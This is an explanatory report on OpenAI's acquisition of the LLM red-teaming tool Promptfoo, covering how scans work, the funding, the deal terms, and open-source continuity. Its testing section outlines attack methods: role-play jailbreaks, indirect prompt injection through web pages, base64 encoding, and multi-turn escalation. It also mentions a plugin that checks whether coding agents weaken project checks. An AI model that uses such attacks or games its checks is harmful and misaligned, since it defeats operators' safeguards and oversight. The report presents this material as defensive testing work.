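# OpenAI's 2026 Acquisition of Promptfoo

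## What is Promptfoo, and how does it test an AI application?

Promptfoo is an open-source program that tests applications built on large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo and build its technology into OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses create and run AI agents. These agents use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Promptfoo's two founders announced the sale the same day, and neither they nor OpenAI gave a price.

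### Origins

Ian Webster, one of those founders, was an engineering manager at the chat service Discord. He ran its developer-platform teams before moving to a team that built language-model products for millions of users. In the 2024 announcement of Promptfoo's first funding round, he wrote that the hardest part of building those products had been making them safe and reliable, and that traditional testing helped little because language models can fail in so many ways.

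One of the Discord products was Clyde, a chatbot launched in March 2023 that ran on OpenAI's models. According to Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, Discord first released Clyde to a small share of its servers, and users soon found that they could get it to produce forbidden content by framing a request as role-play. Discord's teams required a test for every change to a prompt or workflow, and they used an early version of Promptfoo.

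Webster began writing the program while working on Clyde, according to the speaker profile published by AI Engineer, a conference organiser. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's code repository to 28 April 2023 and its first installable package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, to 3 May 2023. The npm date is the safer one for the first public release, since a repository can exist before outsiders can see it. Webster founded the company in 2024 with Michael D'Angelo, a friend who had led engineering at the identity-verification firm Smile Identity.

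At first the program had little to do with security. In September 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described it as a tool for judging the quality of a model's output, and gave the example of checking that an answer did not contain the phrase "AI language model". As late as May 2024, the project's public description, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, was about better prompts and fewer regressions and did not mention attacks. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they changed direction because they found that worries about security and safety were what most often stopped large companies from releasing AI products.

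### Evaluations and red teaming

A language model may give different answers to the same question, and no programmer can list everything a user might type, so reading an AI application's code tells a developer rather little about how it will behave. The developer can instead run an evaluation, or eval, which sends the application a fixed set of inputs and scores its outputs. In a June guide to Promptfoo, OpenAI (2026) divides an evaluation into test data, prompts, models and scoring criteria. For example, a shop might ask its chatbot fifty ordinary questions about returns and check that every answer gives the right deadline. The criterion can be a plain rule, such as requiring the answer to contain "30 days", or a second language model that checks the answer against written instructions.

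Red teaming uses the same machinery with different inputs. The tester attacks the system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before others do. Rather than asking the shop's chatbot about returns, the tester tries to talk it into granting a refund it should refuse or giving out another customer's address. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends both evaluations, to measure whether a system behaves as intended, and red teaming, to see how it behaves under hostile or unexpected input. A chatbot can do very well in evaluations and badly in red teaming, because ordinary customer questions don't test how it responds to attacks.

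The failures a tester can find also depend on whether the target is a bare model or an application built on one. Someone testing a bare model can check whether it produces hate speech, invents facts, repeats personal data from its training material or gives way to a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most businesses, however, don't train models but connect an existing one to documents, databases and tools, and these connections create failures that a bare model cannot have. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker may hide instructions in a web page that the application later reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. An agent with database access may also fetch records that the person asking has no right to see.

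Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* gives the example of a staff chatbot that serves basic employees, HR staff and executives, each with different access. An answer about a planned acquisition may be appropriate for an executive but a leak if given to a junior employee. That depends on the company's rules, not on anything inside the model. Promptfoo therefore advises users who test a model on its own to leave out the access control tests, since there are no access rules to test.

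### A scan from start to finish

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a walkthrough by the security firm NVISO, reduces the process to three models. One writes the attacks, one is the target, and one grades the target's responses. The rest of a scan sets up these models and records what happens.

The user begins with a text file, promptfooconfig.yaml, which they can type themselves or generate by filling in a form in the browser. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists the file's main entries as the target, the plugins, the strategies and the purpose. The purpose describes in ordinary words what the application does, who uses it and what it must not do. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* ranks it as the most important part of the file because it guides both the writing of the attacks and the grading of the responses.

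The target can be a web address that accepts requests, a model from a commercial provider, a page in an automated browser, or anything else the user can reach with a short script. The scanner runs on the user's computer, as Promptfoo's *Getting started* notes, so it can attack any system that computer can reach, including one inside a company's private network.

Promptfoo generates attacks through plugins, each of which produces test inputs for one kind of failure, five by default. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 of them. One tries to extract personal data, and another tries to get the application to enter into unauthorised contracts. A group for coding agents includes a test for whether an agent weakens a project's checks instead of fixing the code. A few plugins use existing sets of test cases from academic research. Users can also write their own rule, such as a ban on refunds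 outside the published period, and Promptfoo will generate attacks on it.

A strategy changes how an attack reaches the target. The simplest strategies rewrite the text by a fixed recipe, for instance into base64, which turns ordinary text into an unreadable run of characters that a filter for forbidden words might miss. According to Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies*, such tricks are easy to detect, and model makers have often patched against them. Strategies that need more computation use an attacking model that revises its attempt after each reply until it succeeds or reaches a set limit. Others spread the attempt over a conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates. Promptfoo estimates that base64 raises the success rate of attacks by 20 to 30%, and gradual escalation by 70 to 90%.

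A single command then generates the attacks, saves them in a second file and sends them to the target. The grader checks each response against the purpose and the plugin's criteria, marks it as a pass or a fail, and scores it from 0 (a complete violation) to 1. The default grader is GPT-5, an OpenAI model, according to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*. If the program cannot parse a response, it records an error instead of a pass or a fail. Users who disagree with the standard criteria can choose another model, supply examples of good and bad responses, or write instructions that take priority over the criteria.

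The report sorts failures by type and severity, shows the exact input and output for each, and suggests fixes such as rewriting the prompt or adding a safeguard. Each failure's severity is the preset level for its plugin, which the user can change. A "critical" rating therefore describes the type of failure, and someone still has to work out how much damage the particular failure could do.

After fixing a problem, the developer runs the scan again. A new prompt, model or connected tool can reintroduce a vulnerability the team had fixed, so many teams add the scan to their continuous integration system, which tests every code change before release. One strategy repeats attacks that the application failed to withstand in earlier scans. According to Promptfoo, a single scan costs anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending mostly on how many model calls the strategies make.

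### What runs where

Promptfoo's GitHub project page, in a copy from April 2026, advertised that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine. This is roughly right for ordinary evaluations. The program runs and stores its results locally, and, according to Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions*, it sends prompts directly to the model provider the user chooses. If that provider is commercial, the prompts leave the machine. Red-team scans work differently because they need models to write the attacks and grade the responses. The table is based on Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* as of October 2026.

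| Step | User has no OpenAI key or login | User supplies an OpenAI key |
|---|---|---|
| Sending attacks to the target | User's machine | User's machine |
| Writing the attacks | Promptfoo's servers | User's OpenAI account, except for plugins and strategies that only Promptfoo's servers can run |
| Grading the responses | Promptfoo's servers | User's OpenAI account |

The plugins that need Promptfoo's servers include those for harmful content, bias, medicine, finance and indirect prompt injection. Two of the three default strategies also need the servers, so a user who supplies a key but keeps the other default settings still depends on them for part of the scan. Promptfoo uses its own servers because it writes its attacks with specialised models that lack the usual restrictions. It also warns that some providers, including Anthropic, may close the account of a customer who generates harmful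 test cases.

When Promptfoo's servers write the attacks, they receive the application's description, the plugin settings and the user's email address. When they grade the results, they receive each attack and the target's full response. If the attack worked, that response may contain confidential records that the application should have protected. Passwords and access tokens that a user pastes into the setup forms also leave the user's computer, but keys stored in its environment settings do not.

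A user can switch off remote generation and run everything on a local model, but the plugins that need Promptfoo's servers then stop working. Promptfoo also concedes that most local models write poor attacks, although it considers them adequate as graders. Switching off remote generation does not cut the program off from the network, since usage statistics, for example, have a separate setting. For complete isolation, the company sells an enterprise version that customers install on their own premises. The documentation is inconsistent about the setting that selects a different model. According to the configuration page, it controls both the writing of attacks and the grading, whereas Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* says it controls only the grading. A user with confidential data would be safer watching the network traffic than relying on either page.

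### What a failure rate measures

In a hypothetical scan, a company tests its customer-service chatbot with 20 plugins at the default of 5 tests each, which produces 100 attacks. It also applies a single-turn strategy that re-encodes each attack, and it keeps the originals, for a total of 200 attacks. Promptfoo counts each request to the target as one probe and does not count the calls that write or grade the attacks, so the scan uses 200 probes. A strategy that revises its attempts would use more, since it may send the target many requests for one attack. The grader marks 14 of the 200 responses as failures, a failure rate of 7%.

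The 7% failure rate depends on which plugins the company runs, so it doesn't mean that the chatbot is 93% safe or that an attacker has a 7% chance of success. If the company adds 20 more plugins, for subjects on which its chatbot never fails, the scan grows to 400 probes, the 14 failures stay, and the rate drops to 3.5% without any change to the chatbot. The results for each plugin can be far more useful than the average. If all 14 failures come from two plugins, with 10 probes each, the chatbot fails 70% of the time on those two subjects and never on the other 18.

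A statistical margin of error would not make the figure reliable, because the 200 probes are not a random sample of the attacks the chatbot will face in use, and half of them are disguised copies of the other half. A real attacker also keeps trying and needs to succeed only once, perhaps with a method that no plugin covers. For similar reasons, Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the manual for another testing toolkit, warns that even a scan without failures is evidence of safety, not a guarantee.

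The rate is more useful for comparing runs. If failures fall from 14 to 4 when the company changes its prompt and reruns the same 200 saved attacks with the same grader, the change probably helped against attacks of this kind. If the company generates new attacks for the second run, they may account for some of the difference.

All of this assumes that the grader is right. Promptfoo uses "false positive" for both kinds of grader mistake, passing a bad response and failing a good one, and attributes most of them to a purpose that lacks detail. Suppose a reviewer reads all 200 responses in the example and finds that 4 of the 14 failures were acceptable, while 10 of the 186 passes gave away customer data. The true number of failures is then 14 − 4 + 10 = 20, or 10% of responses.

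The grader's errors can dominate the result when real failures are rare. If *N* is the number of probes, *F* the number of real failures, *s* the share of real failures that the grader catches and *w* the share of good responses that it wrongly fails, then the expected number of reported failures is *sF* + *w*(*N* − *F*). With *N* = 200 and *w* = 5%, a chatbot with no real failures would still get about 10 reported failures. Promptfoo lets users open each verdict, read the grader's reasoning and correct it. If 14 of the 200 responses are reported as failures, a user can check those by hand in a few minutes. Finding any failures that the grader missed means reading the 186 passes, which far fewer people will have the patience to do.

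## Who funded Promptfoo, and on what terms did OpenAI buy it?

Promptfoo raised $23.4 million in two rounds, about a year apart, before it agreed to join OpenAI. Neither company has published the sale price. The press has often quoted earlier valuations of Promptfoo instead, but these conflict, and an earlier valuation would not establish the sale price anyway.

### The two rounds

Promptfoo raised its first $5 million in a seed round, which is usually a young company's first large investment from outsiders. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, dates it to July 2024. *Promptfoo Stock*, a database entry from the private-share marketplace Nasdaq Private Market, gives 28 June, which may be the day the parties signed.

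Promptfoo also thanked several executives who had invested as individuals, including Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify; Stanislav Vishnevskiy, chief technology officer of Discord, where Webster had worked; and Frederic Kerrest, co-founder of the identity-management company Okta. In the same announcement, Webster argued that the big AI companies' own red teams did not always care about the failures that worry application developers, such as a chatbot promising a customer a free car, and that Promptfoo would be the red team for everyone else.

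The second round, a Series A, raised $18.4 million on 29 July 2025. Insight Partners, a New York firm that invests in software companies, led it, and Andreessen Horowitz invested again. Ganesh Bell, a managing director at Insight, joined Promptfoo's board, which gave Insight a voice in decisions such as a sale. According to Insight Partners' *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), the money was for hiring and for developing the product to meet demand from large companies. In *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, set out plans that focused largely on agents. They wanted to follow an agent through many steps, record each call it made to an outside tool, and replay those calls to check them.

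Investors put $23.4 million into Promptfoo, which gave its main program away and charged for additions, a model known as open core. According to Sacra, free users could send 10,000 probes a month, and companies paid for more probes, shared dashboards, control over what each employee could see, and support. The investors were betting that enough free users would bring in their employers as paying customers.

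### How many people used it

That bet made the number of users one of the company's main selling points, and each announcement gave a higher one.

| Date | Developers | Fortune 500 companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | More than 25,000 | No figure | Promptfoo |
| July 2025 | More than 100,000 | More than 30 | Insight Partners |
| July 2025 | More than 125,000 | "More than 30" and "40+" | Webster and D'Angelo |
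| March 2026 | More than 350,000, with 130,000 active each month | More than 25%, or at least 125 companies | Webster and D'Angelo |

All of these figures come from the company or its investor, and they don't all measure the same thing. In July 2025, the founders wrote that 125,000 developers "use" the program and, further down the same page, that 125,000 "have downloaded" it, though many people download a program, try it once and never return to it. The March 2026 figure of 350,000 includes everyone who has ever used Promptfoo, so it can only go up. The 130,000 monthly users, about 37% of that total, are a better measure of current use, but the company gave no earlier monthly figure for comparison and did not explain how it identifies a user.

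Promptfoo also changed how it counted large companies. In 2025 the founders counted those that ran Promptfoo in production. In 2026 they counted those where teams "rely on it", which might include a company where only one team used the free program. The apparent rise from 30 or 40 companies to at least 125 therefore doesn't measure sales. None of the announcements gives revenue or the number of paying customers.

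Socket's *promptfoo*, a page on a site that checks software packages for security problems, gives the only outside count, 228,000 downloads a week in spring 2026. A company's build system may download the program again before every test run, so a few busy teams can add thousands of downloads. The figure makes it very likely that Promptfoo had a large following, but it doesn't show how many people used it.

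### What the companies agreed

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI and Promptfoo announced an agreement for OpenAI to buy Promptfoo, but they still had to complete the sale. Both companies said completion was subject to "customary closing conditions", which they did not list. Such conditions commonly include shareholder approval and any clearance that competition authorities require.

Promptfoo had 23 employees in engineering, sales and operations, according to Webster and D'Angelo. Halder gives 11 in *Sam Altman's OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agent Security*. The company's own number is the better one, and it fits the "over 20" that Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* took from LinkedIn. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* reports that D'Angelo wrote on LinkedIn that the team would keep building inside OpenAI Frontier.

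OpenAI had launched Frontier a month earlier, on 5 February. It lets companies give their agents shared background information about the business and limit what each agent may see and do. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, these agents may work in customer databases, data warehouses and internal ticketing systems. TechInformed lists HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber as early customers. OpenAI had also recruited the consulting firms Accenture, BCG, Capgemini and McKinsey to help companies move their agents from trials into regular use.

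OpenAI planned to use Promptfoo's technology to add three features to Frontier. The first was automated red teaming, which would test for prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, tool misuse and agents' violations of company policy. The second would connect testing to the systems developers use to write and change their agents, so that they could find and fix problems earlier. The third was reporting, with records of what a company had tested and how the results changed over time, for managers and auditors who have to show that someone is supervising the agents. TechInformed pointed out that OpenAI gave no timetable and did not say whether customers would pay extra.

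### Why they wanted the deal

OpenAI said it bought Promptfoo because businesses that put agents into real work need a systematic way to test them, catch risks before release and keep records. The founders instead emphasized OpenAI's greater resources and the access they would get to research on the models and the systems that run them, and they called the sale the fastest way to continue their work. From outside an AI company, Promptfoo could attack a model and read its replies, but the founders expected that joining OpenAI would let them work on the models and systems that produce those replies.

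Both explanations are plausible, though they come from announcements written to please customers, and neither mentions money or other possible buyers. OpenAI also had a commercial motive that its announcement left out. Rival platforms already had some of these features. According to TechInformed, Google Cloud had introduced a way to evaluate agents, and Amazon's cloud service could detect attacks hidden in prompts. A large company choosing where to run its agents would probably ask OpenAI for the same features. Three days before the Promptfoo announcement, OpenAI had introduced Codex Security, an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in source code and proposes repairs. The two products overlap less than their descriptions might suggest, because Promptfoo attacks a running application instead of examining its code.

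OpenAI could have used Promptfoo's open-source program without buying the company. Promptfoo published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including a competitor, use the code, change it and build it into a product as long as they keep the licence notice with it. The purchase gave OpenAI the 23 people who knew the code best, the paid product and its customers, and the specialised attack models on Promptfoo's servers. It also gave OpenAI control over the original project, which the founders promised to keep open source.

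### When the sale closed

Neither company appears to have announced a closing date. On 10 March, Willkie (2026), the law firm that acted for Insight Partners, wrote that it "is representing" its client in the sale, which suggests that work was still under way. The best evidence of what happened next is a notice dated 16 March 2026 on Promptfoo's project page, which survives in a copy on another code-hosting site. It states that Promptfoo "has joined OpenAI", whereas the founders had written "is joining" a week earlier.

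The change of tense suggests that the sale closed between 10 and 16 March, but a notice to software users is not a legal record, and its wording may be imprecise. By mid-April, Promptfoo's official page described the project as "now part of OpenAI", so the sale had almost certainly closed by then. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that in the autumn OpenAI was recommending Promptfoo as the replacement for its own hosted evaluation service, which it planned to shut down on 30 November.

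### Two valuations and no price

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the parties had not disclosed the terms. Other outlets cited different valuations from PitchBook, which sells data on private investments. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, gives $86 million after the Series A, while CRN gives about $119 million.

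Sacra gives the lower figure more precisely, as $85.5 million, and identifies it as a post-money valuation, which is the company's implied value just after a funding round, including the new money. Confusing this with the pre-money valuation, which excludes the new money, would not explain the gap. Even if $85.5 million were the pre-money figure, adding the $18.4 million Series A would give $103.9 million, still $15.1 million short of $119 million.

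Confusion about the size of the rounds doesn't explain the $33.5 million gap between the valuations either. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) links the $119 million valuation to a $22 million funding round in 2025, but no round of that size took place. The $22 million looks like a total for both rounds, because Nasdaq Private Market lists the Series A at $17 million, which makes $22 million with the seed money. That accounts for a difference of only $1.4 million in the funding.

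PitchBook may have revised its estimate, counted employees' share options differently or recorded a later transaction, but no public source explains the gap. The lower figure has somewhat better support, because both Sacra and Halder give it as a post-money valuation from July 2025. However, they may well have drawn on the same database, so their agreement is only weak evidence for it.

Each valuation implies a different stake for the investors in the Series A. If their money bought only new shares, their stake was the amount they invested divided by the post-money valuation:

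- at $85.5 million, 18.4 ÷ 85.5 = 21.5% of the company;
- at $119 million, 18.4 ÷ 119 = 15.5%.

Sacra describes the $23.4 million total as primary funding, meaning investors paid it to the company for new shares, so the assumption is reasonable. Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz shared this stake, and neither has published the size of its portion.

The sale price is undisclosed and could be higher or lower than either valuation. A funding round's valuation takes the share price investors paid for a small part of the company and applies it to all the shares. OpenAI was buying the whole company more than seven months later, when Promptfoo claimed nearly three times as many users, which might have pushed the price well above both figures. But startups sometimes sell for less than their last valuation, for instance when revenue is disappointing or money runs short.

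The investors' returns can't be calculated for the same reason, and knowing the price would only partly help. If OpenAI paid $200 million and every share received the same amount, the Series A investors would have received $43 million with a 21.5% stake, or 2.3 times their money. With a 15.5% stake, they would have received $31 million, or 1.7 times. New shares issued after July 2025 would reduce either amount. Venture investors also often have the right to recover their investment before founders and employees receive anything. At a price of $50 million, a 21.5% stake would be worth about $10.8 million, but the Series A investors could recover their full $18.4 million if they had that right. Promptfoo has not published the terms of its shares.

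Neither company has said how much of the price was cash and how much was stock. OpenAI has bought other companies with its own stock. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), which worked on the purchase of the hardware startup io Products, puts that deal at about $6.5 billion in stock, and eWeek's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security* reports that OpenAI paid around $100 million in equity for the health technology startup Torch. It may have done the same here, in which case the sellers' return depends on the price they eventually get for their OpenAI shares.

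A later filing could still supply the missing figures. *OpenAI's S-1 Filing* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Outsiders cannot read the confidential draft. A PitchBook note that summer (2026) reported that OpenAI's management had chosen to wait for a listing in 2027, hoping for a $1 trillion valuation. Even a public version of the S-1 might not mention Promptfoo's price, since $119 million is about 0.01% of $1 trillion and companies seldom itemise purchases that small.

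## What happened to Promptfoo and its open-source code after the sale?

Eight months after the announcement, Promptfoo's code was still public, MIT-licensed and regularly updated. OpenAI had also recommended the program as the replacement for an evaluation service of its own. The paid side is harder to track, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced the release of any of the three features it planned for OpenAI Frontier.

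### The promises and the record

In March 2026, Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would remain open source and continue to support many model providers, and that customers would keep their service and support. OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project. Infosecurity Magazine reported this as a commitment to keep the entire current product suite open source, but that can't be quite right because the suite included a paid enterprise product.

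On 9 March, neither company named a licence, set a release schedule, promised to keep accepting outside contributions or said how long the promises would last. A notice dated 16 March on Promptfoo's project page described the program as "open source and MIT licensed".

The table compares these promises, and two things nobody promised, with the latest evidence. The evidence comes from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), Promptfoo's official project page and the price list in Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. A commit is one recorded change to the code.

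| What users might expect | Promised in March 2026? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | Yes | Public, with new commits on 9 November |
| The same licence | Yes, from 16 March | MIT on 9 November |
| Support for many model providers | Yes | All providers included in the free plan in September |
| Service to paying customers | Yes | Two paid plans on offer in September |
| Regular releases | No | Version 0.125.1 on 25 October |
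| Review of outside contributions | No | An open invitation to contribute in April, but no figures since |

Agent Security Index took its figures from GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Promptfoo had 26,998 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. NVIDIA's scanner garak was second among the ten open-source tools compared, with 9,967. Stars accumulate over the years, so they show little about what happened after March, and the releases are better evidence. The listing *github promptfoo/promptfoo 0.120.12* (2026) dates that version to 12 January, and by late October the project had reached 0.125.1.

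The available commit counts are too rough to determine whether work slowed. Promptfoo's project page showed 8,187 commits in April, and a user's personal copy showed 8,699 in August. The difference of 512 is roughly 130 a month, compared with an average of about 230 a month over the project's first three years. But the copy's owner may not have updated it for weeks, in which case the official project had more commits by August. Commits also range from a corrected typo to a large new feature.

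OpenAI has kept the promise about other companies' models so far. Suphi Cankurt's entry on Promptfoo at AppSecSanta, a directory of security tools, lists recent additions including support for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and better support for Amazon's Bedrock service. At least one of the listed releases came after the sale, since it works with an image model whose first version OpenAI dates to 21 April 2026.

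It is harder to tell how outside programmers have fared, because Cankurt's count of 394 contributors as of 6 November includes Promptfoo's own staff and everyone who contributed before the sale. Promptfoo has communicated a little less with users. Its *Release Notes* summarized new features for every month from July 2025 to January 2026, but as of July 2026 there were no later summaries. The full list of changes was still on GitHub.

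Neither company appears to have announced a change in how Promptfoo handles users' data. But when a free scan sends an application's description and responses to Promptfoo's servers, that data now goes to a business that OpenAI owns.

### What the MIT licence secures

The code that Promptfoo has already published is under the MIT licence, which has no expiry date and no clause that lets the owner withdraw it. Anyone with a copy of version 0.125.1 can therefore keep using it on the same terms. If OpenAI deleted the official repository, users could continue from one of the many existing copies.

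But the licence does not oblige OpenAI to publish anything more. OpenAI could release the next version under stricter terms and include outside contributors' work in it, because the MIT licence lets anyone reuse the code this way. The software company HashiCorp made a similar change to the licence of Terraform, a popular program for managing cloud servers, in 2023. Some users responded by developing the last open version themselves, under the name OpenTofu.

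OpenAI could weaken the free program in ways that are harder to notice than a new licence, by moving the program's engineers to other work or adding new features only to a paid product. Cankurt's entry still describes the project's future as unclear, which is accurate in this sense.

Promptfoo would soon have problems if it were not maintained, because the models it tests and uses change often. OpenAI plans to retire more than 30 models between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027. These include GPT-5, Promptfoo's default grader according to its documentation, which OpenAI plans to retire on 11 December. Promptfoo added support for GPT-5 in August 2025, so this default may well predate the sale. If GPT-5 is still the default, Promptfoo will have to replace it. Anyone comparing a scan from November with one from January would then need to check that the same model graded both.

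If OpenAI let the program decline, users could start a fork, a copy of the code that others develop independently. It would start with everything needed for ordinary evaluations, including the connections to model providers. Red teaming would be much harder to reproduce, because some of the plugins and default strategies work only with Promptfoo's servers. The MIT licence covers the published code, but not access to those servers or the specialised attack models that run on them. A fork's developers would have to train or find models that will write attacks, and pay to run them.

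Anyone who forked Promptfoo would also lose a source of new attacks. Sacra argues that Promptfoo's large user base exposes it early to new kinds of failure, which the company then covers in the plugins everyone uses. A fork would start with few users and would probably need a new name, so people who typed the usual installation command would still get OpenAI's version.

Cankurt counts 2,663 forks of Promptfoo on GitHub, but this includes any copy made with GitHub's fork button, often just to propose a small change. None of the other nine open-source tools that Agent Security Index compares is a fork of Promptfoo. The original is still under active development, so developers have had little reason to start a separate version.

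### The limit of 10,000 probes

Promptfoo gives free users 10,000 red-team probes a month and does not count ordinary evaluations toward that limit. That is enough for 50 scans of 200 probes, or about two every working day, which should be plenty for a small team. Strategies that try each attack several times use up the allowance faster. A scan of 100 attacks with ten attempts each would use 1,000 probes, so the team could run it only ten times a month.

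Promptfoo attributes the limit to the cost of running the models that write attacks and grade responses. The limit probably predates the sale, but the evidence is indirect. In September 2025 Promptfoo introduced a licence under which companies paid only for the red-team tests they ran, and a month later it began showing users an estimate of how many probes a scan would need. It was therefore already counting probes and charging by use. But the entries for these changes don't mention a free allowance of 10,000 probes, and the Sacra profile that gives this figure also discusses the acquisition, so it doesn't show that the allowance is older. The limit is a condition of the hosted service, so OpenAI could lower it without changing the software licence.

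### OpenAI closes its own evaluation service

OpenAI already had an evaluation service called Evals, which ran tests on OpenAI's platform and displayed the results in a browser. According to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*, it could also test other companies' models. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), the October launch post for a set of tools for building agents, listed manual evaluation work among the problems developers had faced. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

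According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evals would become read-only on 31 October, and the Evals service would shut down on 30 November. OpenAI had made existing evals read-only by mid-November, and its *Working with evals* still gave the same shutdown date on 24 November. Evals has probably closed, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it.

The work involved in the move depends on how a team scores its outputs. OpenAI's example for Evals is a model that sorts IT support tickets into hardware, software and other. A person labels each test ticket in advance, and the grader checks that the model's answer matches the label exactly. To rebuild this in Promptfoo, a developer copies the prompt, model choice and tickets into a configuration file and adds a rule requiring an exact match. The new rule should produce the same results for the same answers.

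Other graders need more care. In its migration guide, OpenAI warns that text-similarity scores may differ between the systems. It also tells developers to check any rebuilt grader before relying on it to detect a decline in quality, especially if the grader is a language model. Suppose an application passed 92 of 100 tests in Evals and passes 87 in Promptfoo. The application may have got worse, or the new grader may be stricter. A developer can find out by running the new grader on the old answers, but only if they saved those answers before Evals closed. Agents and custom tools also need separate setup.

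OpenAI seems at first to have planned a shortcut for moving evals to Promptfoo. The migration guide mentioned a button that would export an eval as a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's developer forum, cboisen asked about the button and wrote that the menu in the guide did not exist in the real interface, and that the available export seemed to produce only a data file. Another participant replied that such a file holds the results of a finished run, and that OpenAI offered the runnable export only for some types of eval.

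The discussion ended without a solution, and OpenAI's forum index lists its last activity as 3 July. By October, OpenAI's guide no longer included the export steps and covered only rebuilding by hand, which is stronger evidence that the feature was missing than one user's complaint. OpenAI had apparently abandoned the shortcut, at least in its public instructions.

The closure of Evals may be more reassuring to Promptfoo's users than the promises made in March. OpenAI has sent its own customers to the open-source program, so neglecting the program would inconvenience them. However, Evals was a hosted service, whereas developers run the free version of Promptfoo themselves. A team that wants someone else to host its tests and results has to consider a paid plan.

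### The paid product and OpenAI Frontier

In September 2026, about six months after the acquisition was announced, Promptfoo was still advertising two paid plans. Enterprise includes continuous monitoring and guaranteed levels of support. On-Premise, which customers install themselves, comes with an engineer assigned to the installation. Promptfoo negotiates the price of each plan with the customer. These listings are weak evidence of how well existing customers have fared.

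OpenAI now also offers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming, which tests AI applications and agents for enterprise customers. Its documentation refers developers who want an open-source tool to Promptfoo. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have permission to test, and they need OpenAI's written consent before using the service to look for vulnerabilities in anyone else's code, including open-source code. The MIT licence on Promptfoo's open-source program sets no such condition.

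OpenAI does not explain how this service relates to Promptfoo Enterprise. It could be the same product under a new name, a new product built with Promptfoo's technology, or one developed separately. A company choosing between the two would have to ask OpenAI which one it intends to keep.

OpenAI Red Teaming resembles the first of the three features that OpenAI announced for Frontier in March, automated red teaming built into the platform, but the service's documentation does not mention Frontier. There appears to be no public record that OpenAI has released the other two features, the closer link between testing and development and the reports for managers and auditors. OpenAI may have supplied some of the features to Frontier customers without announcing it.

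## What did the sale mean for independent safety testing?

A company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model may want to test it without relying on OpenAI. Until March 2026 it could use Promptfoo, a testing program that no model maker owned. OpenAI now owns both Promptfoo and the model. Businesses also use Promptfoo to test models from OpenAI's rivals. How much independence these companies lost through the sale depends on how they define independence.

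### Four meanings of independence

A test can be independent in its ownership, its choice of attacks, its grading or its publication, and the sale affected these very unevenly.

| Question | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the tool? | Promptfoo's founders, investors and other shareholders | OpenAI |
| Who chooses the tests? | The user, from plugins and defaults set by Promptfoo | The user, from plugins and defaults set by OpenAI's staff |
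| Who grades the answers? | A model that the user can replace | A model that the user can replace |
| Who decides what to publish? | The user | The user |

Ownership was the only thing the sale changed completely. Users still choose their plugins and can write their own, but few will read all 157, and anyone who accepts the defaults now accepts OpenAI's selection. These settings matter even if nobody alters the scores. OpenAI notes in its guidance on third-party evaluations that the setup around a model can change its performance, for instance by affecting how it uses tools or recovers from mistakes.

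The sale may not have changed how Promptfoo grades tests. Its default grader is an OpenAI model and probably was before the sale, in which case users who kept the default were already relying on OpenAI's judgement.

A company that scans its own chatbot also never had a fully independent test, because it describes the chatbot's purpose, picks the attacks, decides whether anyone else sees the failures, and usually wants a good result. Promptfoo made the test independent of the company's model supplier, but it could not give customers or regulators a test that was independent of the company.

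### The conflict of interest

In *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (Webster and Midha, 2024), a podcast episode from Promptfoo's investor Andreessen Horowitz, Webster called it "not acceptable to just have safety in the domain of the foundation model labs". He said that perhaps five big labs could afford specialised red teams, while everyone else was left in the dark. He proposed open-source tools for all developers.

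Strictly speaking, Webster was talking about who can use the tools, and a free program owned by OpenAI still meets that standard. But Promptfoo also contrasted open tools with "proprietary lock-in" when it announced its first funding round. OpenAI, one of the labs Webster had in mind, now controls the official version of the tool he offered as the alternative.

*OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* (2026), a blog post published on the day of the announcement, argues that a red-teaming tool is valuable because the evaluator has no stake in the result. A company that uses Promptfoo to test its OpenAI chatbot can no longer tell a regulator that the tool is independent, even if the scan runs exactly as before. The post concedes that the purchase doesn't prove the testing has become less rigorous.

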